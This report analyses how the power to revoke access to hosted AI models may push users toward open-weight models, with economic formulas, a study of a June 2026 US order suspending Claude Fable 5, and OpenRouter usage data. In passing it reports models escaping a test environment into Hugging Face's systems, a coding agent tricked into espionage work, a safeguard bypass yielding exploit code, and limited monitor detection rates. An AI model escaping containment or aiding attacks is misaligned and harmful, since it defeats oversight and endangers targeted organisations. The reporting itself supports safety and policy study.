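# When the power to cut off access to AI drives users to models nobody can switch off

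## What revoking access means and why it can drive users away

Most people who use an advanced AI model don't have a copy of it. They use a hosted model, which runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and they reach it through a website, an app or their own software. Whoever runs the servers can refuse the next request, so users have access only as long as somebody else allows it. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can download the weights and run the model, though the developer may keep the training data and methods private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) stresses that users can run and adapt such a model without depending on a central provider.

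Revocation means ending a user's access to a model or service, whoever orders it and for whatever reason. A developer might close an account over fraud or retire an old model. A government might order a company to stop serving foreigners, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. The supplier might also go out of business. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) take this possibility seriously in *Sovereign by necessity?* because the leading AI companies borrow and spend so far ahead of their earnings. An emergency shutdown is a rapid halt of a model, or of some of its uses, meant to stop serious harm that is happening or about to happen. It usually involves revoking somebody's access, but most revocations don't involve an emergency.

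The power to shut off a hosted model makes it safer for society but less dependable for customers. Some customers may respond by moving to systems with less oversight or none, which is called displacement in this report. If enough customers move, or if those most likely to cause harm do, the power to shut off models could make AI use less safe overall.

### From one account to a whole data center

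Large AI systems run across many machines and have no single "kill switch" of the kind politicians like to speak of. Companies are instead experimenting with layers of controls, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts these controls by intervention level, meaning the layer of technology at which somebody acts. The levels run from chips and buildings up to the software and networks through which a model reaches the outside world. Each level has an owner, the organization with the technical means to carry out a halt, and the owner need not be the company that made the model.

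A halt can be narrow or broad at every level. A network operator can temporarily block a single internet address or cut the connections among many. A data center operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Software allows narrower halts. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, a product for stopping AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Its operator can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account in an emergency. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

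How broad a halt must be depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or restricting one account may be enough, and other customers won't notice. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its developer's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, coordinated by the different parties that control them. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will stop the incident, and to know who controls it and how to reach them. That advice protects bystanders and could limit displacement, because customers have far less reason to fear a switch that cuts off one attacker than one that cuts off everybody.

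### The safety case for a shutdown option

A developer that hosts a model keeps control over it after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the ways it can use that control: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, detecting unusual activity, updating safeguards, investigating abuse, revoking access, and withdrawing the model. The developer loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

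In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, for which OpenAI could not do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the host of a closed model can also roll out a fix to every user, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will install it.

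Deliberate misuse strengthens the safety case for being able to revoke access. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tricked the company's coding agent by falsely presenting the work as defensive security testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organizations. Because the attackers were customers of a hosted product, Anthropic could detect them and cut off their access.

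A model can also do damage that no customer intended. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. OpenAI then overhauled its emergency procedure. An AI monitor now reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says, according to Axios, that the current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

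How easily an AI can be shut down depends heavily on where it is running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it technically straightforward to shut down a rogue AI, or one that an attacker is using for a large cyberattack, as long as it stays inside data centers. They are unsure that any method would work on a system that has spread across personal computers.

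Revoking access can stop a problem only if somebody notices it in time, and monitoring has a mixed record. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only 8 in all ten trials. So the safety that revoking access adds is well short of total.

### The user's choice

A law-abiding company choosing an AI supplier has other things on its mind. It wants the most useful model, and it wants the model to be there next month. A simple formula captures the choice. The user stays with the hosted model as long as

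V − p × L > A

where V is the value of the hosted model to the user and A is the value of the best alternative. L is the loss that a cut-off would cause. The remaining term, p, is revocation risk: the chance, as the user sees it, of losing access for reasons outside the user's control.

Suppose that V is 100, A is 90 and L is 200. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative. The loss can be larger than the value of the model because, when service stops, a firm that has built its products around one supplier also has its work interrupted, and its engineers have to rebuild. At a revocation risk of 3%, staying is worth 100 − 6 = 94, so the user stays. At 5%, staying is worth 90, the same as the alternative, and above 5% the user leaves. In general, the break-even risk is (V − A)/L, the hosted model's lead divided by the loss from a cut-off.

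So a hosted model can be clearly better and still lose the customer over a 5% risk. Its lead is not large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If the lead narrows and A rises from 90 to 98 in the example, the break-even chance falls from 5% to 1%.

The lead of closed models over open ones varies by task, though. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, they found that it did not achieve the most severe kind of software break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty on average. A security firm that needs to find exploitable flaws before attackers do has a strong reason to stay with a hosted model despite some revocation risk, but a firm that wants summaries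 of contracts probably doesn't.

The alternative also has risks, which the user should subtract from A. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, but its developer may stop publishing new ones or publish them on stricter terms. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for models whose training data and methods are also public, warns that an organization relying on someone else's successive releases could reach a "dead end". Governments might also intervene. Woodward and Rogoyski point to reports in July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. They recommend that anyone who relies on such a model as a fallback keep the weights and the computers to run them, instead of counting on a download site. If these risks take four points off A, it falls to 86, and the user tolerates a revocation risk of up to 7%.

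### Hedging is not leaving

Users can also hedge by continuing to use the hosted model while keeping a second supplier or a downloaded model ready. Suppose maintaining the backup takes away 2 points but reduces the loss from a revocation from 200 points to 50. The table compares the three options.

| Revocation risk | Stay without a backup | Stay with a backup | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 97.5 | 90 |
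| 5% | 90 | 95.5 | 90 |
| 10% | 80 | 93 | 90 |
| 20% | 60 | 88 | 90 |

On these figures, a backup pays for itself once the risk passes about 1.3%, but the user does not leave until it passes 16%. Between those points, the user pays for a backup but still sends every ordinary request to a system that somebody oversees. A cheap backup can therefore keep people on hosted models who would otherwise leave. The logic is similar for a government, but the sums are larger. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestically controlled computing for sensitive public work costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, while a country training its own frontier models would need billions.

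An emergency shutdown has less effect on users who hedge, because they can carry on with the backup. Whether that matters depends on the emergency. A hospital that keeps working through an outage does no harm, and its backup may even make officials more willing to order a halt. An attacker with a backup, however, can continue the attack. If the danger comes from the developer's own agents, as in the Hugging Face incident, customers' backups make no difference.

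Download counts don't distinguish companies that download a model as insurance from those that have moved for good. Even real moves may not last. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) follows Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, after internet providers blocked it in August 2022. Discussion shifted to the messaging service Telegram within days, then drifted back when the forum became available again. The parallel is loose, because forum members return for each other's company and AI users return for a better model, but it is a reason to distrust figures from the first week after a cut-off.

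### When a switch makes AI use safer overall

The public authority or developer that decides whether to keep a switch has a different sum to do. Take as a baseline a hosted model that nobody can cut off, so that no user leaves for fear of revocation. No real hosted model is like that, since an operator can always stop the servers, but the comparison isolates what the switch changes. Now add the switch. A share x of users leaves. The use of each person who remains becomes safer by an amount B, because the operator can stop misuse. The use of each person who leaves becomes riskier by an amount D. The net gain per user is

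(1 − x) × B − x × D

which is positive only while x is below B/(B + D). With B at 10 and D at 5, the limit is 10/15. The switch makes AI use safer overall unless more than two thirds of users leave.

That margin probably overstates the benefit of the switch. People who move to a downloaded model escape revocation, but also the monitoring and updated safeguards they would have had in the baseline, so D could easily be larger than B. If D is 30, the limit drops to a quarter of users, and if D is 90, it drops to a tenth.

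Most users, however, are harmless whichever model they use. Somebody who edits letters on a downloaded model endangers no one, and D for that person is close to zero. Open-weight models also bring benefits that the formula leaves out, such as private use, adaptation to neglected languages, research that others can repeat, and less dependence on a few companies. Toh and Jain acknowledge these benefits even though they oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models.

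A government might try to keep x low by restricting open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that policies aimed solely at restricting these models may reduce visibility without reducing risk proportionally. In the formula, such a policy might lower x but raise D for those who leave anyway.

### Who leaves matters more than how many

The two-thirds rule has a serious weakness because it relies on averages. In a group of 100 users, 90 might be ordinary, each with a B of 2 and a D of 1, and 10 might be dangerous, each with a B of 82 and a D of 41. The averages are still 10 and 5, so the rule still tolerates the loss of two thirds of users. But if only the 10 dangerous users leave, the gain from those who remain is 180 and the loss from those who left is 410, so the switch has made matters worse with just a tenth of users gone. If all 90 ordinary users leave and the 10 dangerous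 ones stay, the gain is 820 and the loss is 90, so the switch is well worth having.

People who plan to break the rules have the most to fear from losing access, so they would plausibly leave first. Social media bans on whole communities offer some evidence. *The Great Ban* (2024) studied Reddit's closure of around 2,000 forums in 2020 and found that 15.6% of the affected users abandoned the site. They included some of the most toxic users, and those who stayed became only modestly less toxic. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studied two banned communities that set up their own sites. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. In one of them, which had formed around Donald Trump, the users who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalization than before. That would be a small x with a large D. However, these users had already lost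 their forums, whereas an AI user who leaves over revocation risk is responding to a loss that might never happen. Abusive posts are also a poor proxy for cyberattacks.

More direct evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its explanation that attackers combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers using open models are already outside anyone's oversight. If they chose those models for their price or to avoid monitoring, they are not evidence for or against a shutdown option, and the case for it rests on the dangerous users who remain on hosted models. These include customers of illegal resellers, whose access an operator can still cut off if it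 traces it.

### A switch that exists and a switch in use

Revocation risk depends on what users expect, so a kill switch can raise it before anyone uses the switch. Before the present disputes, the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposed proposals to build remote controls into American AI chips, arguing that users at home and abroad would fear that the US government could shut down their computing clusters. It also predicted that the cost of the controls would make the chips less competitive. These were an opponent's predictions, and the paper gave no evidence of lost sales.

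Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) have since formalized this argument in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, a dominant country supplies something other countries need, such as payment services. The others first decide how far to rely on it. The dominant country can then threaten to withdraw the service unless they make concessions. Because the others foresee the threat, they subsidize alternatives at home and restrict use of the foreign service. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely, and all of them end up worse off than if there had been neither threats nor defenses. If the dominant country can commit in advance to limiting its threats, the others keep using the service and benefit from it, and the dominant country keeps more influence than it would have without the commitment.

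Complete separation is an extreme result from a deliberately simple model whose actors are governments, not individual customers, but two of the model's lessons carry over to AI. First, users leave because of how they expect the power to cut off access to be used, and a credible limit on its use can change that expectation without removing the power. Second, a modest backup protects users from pressure even if most of their use stays where it was, because leverage in the model falls steeply as control of a supply drops from 95% to 85%.

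Why users expect access to be revoked matters as much as how often they expect it. When an operator cuts off a criminal, other customers learn little about their own risk of losing access. They learn much more when access becomes a bargaining tool. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producing states to attach conditions to continued access, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, and they cite the United Arab Emirates as a country that has accepted such terms from the United States. They argue that this kind of coercion encourages others to leave.

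Commercial motives raise the same suspicion. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the documentation that it had limited the model's help with building frontier AI systems, and that users would not see when the limit applied. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and it estimated that the limit would affect 0.03% of developers. Ready (2026), who develops a small travel app that includes custom-trained models, objected in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that a customer who got a bad answer could not tell whether the model was confused or a hidden policy had taken effect. Anthropic had reduced the quality of the model's help rather than revoked access, but this gave customers a similar reason to doubt the supplier.

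In the earlier example, the user left once the risk of revocation passed 5%. Suppose the risk is 7%, made up of a 1% chance of a cut-off for safety and a 6% chance of one for political or commercial advantage. The user leaves entirely because of the political and commercial risk, since they would have stayed at 1%. A promise to give up those uses of the switch would keep this user only if the user believed it, and a government that wants leverage can always describe its order as a safety measure.

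## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two AI models. It cited national security but published neither the order nor its evidence, so customers and allied governments had to work out for themselves whether the order was a safety measure or a show of power.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities, but judged it too good at finding software flaws for general release, according to the Center for AI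 Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

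Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It couldn't use location instead, because the order covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a visa but not an American living in Toronto. Within hours the company switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the ban on Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use the model again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic restored it worldwide on July 1. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer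 for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still negotiating their access with the government.

The direct damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8. But some business software switches automatically to a supplier's latest model, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for such hidden connections. Woodward and Rogoyski report that firms that had built the models into their operations stopped mid-task, usually with no remedy under their contracts. Existing continuity plans didn't help much, because they prepare a company for a supplier's failure, and here the supplier was working normally but the law forbade it to deliver.

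### An export license for a running service

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. The department can send one without first publishing a rule or waiting for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never used one so broadly, or to stop people from using an AI model.

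Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions the department relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country, and the firm found no precedent for that.

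It is also doubtful that a hosted model's reply is an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A foreign Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights may well receive technology in this sense, but a customer types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

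Past practice supports this reading. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that its members thought the department lacked that power.

One possible defense for Commerce is that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which somebody asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review answers this with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

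Commerce could also base the order on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks some of a model's outputs arguably fit this definition. That would justify a control on dangerous answers. A ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

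In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, but its June 2026 order went further than the rule had, covering the running service as well as the weights. Open-weight models are harder to restrict this way because the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic had a plausible claim to that exemption. The publisher of a freely downloadable model would presumably have a stronger one, so such orders work best against models whose operators can comply with them.

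Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. It has since tightened the rules on remote access to chips. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the new November 16 rules require overseas data centers that serve companies in countries such as China to identify their end users. Those rules don't settle whether a chatbot's reply to a customer abroad is an export.

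### What set off the order

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers that described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

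Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model in the test could produce the one demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 therefore already had the ability that had alarmed the government, and the government could not remove it by sending a letter to a developer.

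The company ran these tests on its own product during a dispute about it. They also cover only the behavior in the Amazon report, and closed models keep a large lead on harder attacks, as the government tests of the later Kimi K3 showed. But outsiders made similar criticisms. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, quotes a researcher who reviewed the findings and saw only questions that "normal defenders would ask AI".

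The government's reasons are known mainly from interviews and social media posts. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass and that Anthropic refused to fix it or pull the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". In remarks reproduced by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

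The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic itself had considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly. If users can easily bypass Fable 5's safeguards, they have something close to Mythos 5. An official who hears of one successful bypass cannot tell within hours whether it will also work for more dangerous requests.

In reply, Anthropic classified the Amazon finding as a minor bypass of its filters. It sets the filters to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure lets through one of those and not a real attack. A "universal" bypass would open up a whole class of harmful abilities, and Anthropic says that no tester had found one for Fable 5. The classification looks right on the published evidence, but Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the report and the evidence, and officials did not have the results on June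 12.

### The terms of return

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

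The restored model was therefore slightly less useful to programmers than the one they had lost, which lowered V a little in the earlier formula for a user's choice. The order had also given them reason to raise their estimate of p, the risk of revocation. But the fallback is much less disruptive than the original order, because the customer still gets an answer from an older model and can carry on working.

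Anthropic also made commitments to the government:

- Officials will get early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will tell officials promptly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes.
- It will assign staff and computing power to government testing and joint research.
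- It will work toward a voluntary security standard for all developers of advanced models.

Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how severe a bypass is. A bypass scores higher if it gives attackers much more than existing tools do, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to find. Governments had no agreed standard for when to act on the discovery of a bypass, and Anthropic hoped the scale would help supply one.

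### A request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

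OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, each approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected them to vet individual customers. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders and foreign partners.

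CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release two days later. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited President Trump's June 2 executive order, which set up voluntary testing of new models and ruled out mandatory federal licensing before release.

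The restriction on GPT-5.6 did less damage than the one on Fable 5 because it delayed access by two weeks and didn't break products that customers had already built. To a foreign company assessing its suppliers, though, the two cases look alike, since both times the US government had a say in who could use the best American models and when. The voluntary restriction may even be harder to contest, because customers left out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no order to challenge in court, as Legion LegalTech did, only OpenAI's decision to cooperate.

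### What other governments said and did

European officials objected within days. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said Europe was not a security risk. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports reactions from national politicians. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national security. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it.

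Several governments asked Washington for access. The British prime minister's office sought an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union also held talks with Washington. Days before the order, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency. At their summit in France, G7 leaders considered a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, three diplomats told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks.

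New funding or laws that resulted from the order are much harder to find. The European Commission's technology sovereignty package came out on June 3, nine days before the letter. In India, Business Today (2026) presented government backing for 12 AI projects as a response to the ban, but Outlook Business notes that the government had selected the 12 companies earlier in the year. Indian commentators called for a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year, but nobody had committed the money.

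By early July, India's IT ministry was building its own capability to test critical software and cybersecurity systems instead of waiting for access to Mythos 5, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026). This was a narrow, sensible hedge, since it gave the ministry a substitute for the one job it had wanted the American model to do.

In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, signed the declaration in Washington, where he mainly asked for guarantees of future access to American AI. He returned without any, as Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank.

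The reaction consisted mostly of speeches and requests for readmission. That is weak evidence of displacement, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because governments take years to build computing centers and six months is too short for angry speeches to affect budgets.

### Secretary Rubio's cable

On July 16 Secretary of State Marco Rubio cabled American diplomats around the world, telling them to push back against claims that the United States had a "kill switch" in its technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, a Reuters report, quotes the cable's central denial: "There is no government 'magic button.'" In Rubio's view, pausing narrow uses of a new technology or asking for a 30-day testing window before release did not count as a kill switch. The cable did not mention Anthropic or the June order.

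Diplomats were also to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures that limit American technology firms' access to foreign markets. They were to describe American AI as the best available and attempts to build rivals from scratch as a waste of time and resources.

Rubio was right that no official can turn off a model by pressing a button, since the government needed a company to carry out its order. But the company complied within hours. The cable's description also doesn't fit the June order, which barred foreigners from using Fable 5 for any purpose, even translating a letter, rather than pausing a narrow use. The testing window comes from the executive order of June 2, a separate and much milder policy. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, drew the opposite conclusion from Rubio's and said that the United States had a real kill switch and was "more than willing to use it".

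Writing in October, Reiners agreed with Rubio that the fears were overblown. He saw the order as a hasty response to an alleged bypass, made using export controls because no other tool was available. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argued, it had better ways than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers. But he thought denials would not be enough and Washington should guarantee access. American officials wanted loyal customers abroad while keeping the right to use their dependence as leverage. In his view, this made Chinese open-weight models more attractive, because they are cheap and perform nearly as well as American ones.

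Reiners also found a precedent in the administration's 2025 decision to relax controls on Nvidia chips for China, which it made because it feared handing the market to Huawei, a Chinese competitor. Officials evidently understood, at least with chips, that a restriction can drive customers to another supplier.

### A short safety pause or an arbitrary order

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, allows that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate but rejects the idea that it was a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. Much of the record supports this view. The government had a specific trigger and lifted the controls after Anthropic had dealt with it, and the episode lasted 18 days. The government also made no known demand of any foreign government, though one would expect such a demand if access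 had been a bargaining tool.

Critics who call the order arbitrary point to the choice of target. In February the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. EFF, the digital rights group, argues that the administration repeatedly singled out one company while cutting back regulation for the whole industry. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, although Anthropic had found that it could do the same things. Relations improved after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump at the G7 summit, a meeting that should not have mattered if the order rested on a purely technical finding.

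The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the charge of a vendetta, because it shows that officials were also worried about the cyber abilities of another company's model. It doesn't remove the charge entirely, because OpenAI got a request about an unreleased product, while Anthropic got a binding order about one already on the market. Sacks would say that Anthropic had turned down a request first.

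The procedure is harder to defend than the motive. Commerce published no criteria, gave Anthropic no details in the letter and at first made no exception for allies or for foreign employees who might have helped fix the problem. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the lack of a trusted, standard process for judging such risks and of proportionate remedies. Anthropic's June 12 statement still supported letting the government block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law, and Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived.

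A user deciding whether to rely on American models doesn't need to settle why officials issued the order. Even if Christakis is right that they sincerely feared an attack, the user still has to ask how often they will fear one again. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, so people will keep finding them. If officials will take a model away from everyone over a narrow bypass, revocation risk is high for every advanced hosted model, however good their intentions. If they act only on severe bypasses, the risk could be quite low. On the scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting, the June 2026 bypass would presumably score low for what it gave an attacker, since a model that anyone can download was able to do the same.

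## Whether users moved to open-weight models

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days in June 2026. Less than a week after it disappeared, the Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.2, a strong new coding model, available for anyone to download. These weeks are a good time to look for evidence that the power to cut off access drives users to open-weight models. Use of open-weight models rose in June, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise the order caused, because these models were also much cheaper than American ones and had been gaining for months.

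If users moved to open-weight models because they were cheaper, use should have grown gradually, with a jump whenever a good new version came out. A sudden increase in the risk of losing access should instead have made use grow faster just after June 12, most of all among foreigners, whom the order targeted.

### The OpenRouter figures

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of models. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post from shortly after Fable 5's return, used OpenRouter's data feed to calculate each supplier's share of use in each of four weeks. Fable 5 appeared and disappeared in the second week, and GLM-5.2 reached the marketplace at the start of the third. The last row of the table adds up the shares of the five Chinese suppliers, whose leading models are all open-weight.

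| Share of tokens (%) | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.1 |
| Tencent | 13.6 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
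| Five Chinese suppliers together | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |

The last row shows that the Chinese suppliers together held about two thirds of the traffic both before and after the order. That makes it hard to believe the post's conclusion that GLM took most of the 3.1 points Anthropic lost in two weeks. While GLM gained, DeepSeek lost 6.8 points and Tencent lost 3, so much of GLM's gain probably came from other Chinese open-weight models. Among the American companies, Google lost the most, even though the order didn't apply to it.

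The size of Anthropic's loss also depends on the starting week. Its share rose in the second week because many developers were trying out Fable 5, which had just launched. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share was down by only 1.5 points at the end of June. Its traffic rose over that period from roughly 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion tokens a week, because the whole marketplace grew from about 24 trillion to 32 trillion. Anthropic's traffic in the last week would have been about 8% higher if it had kept its pre-launch share, and about 18% higher if it had kept its launch-week share. Those shortfalls are modest, though Fable 5 might have raised Anthropic's share further if it had stayed on sale.

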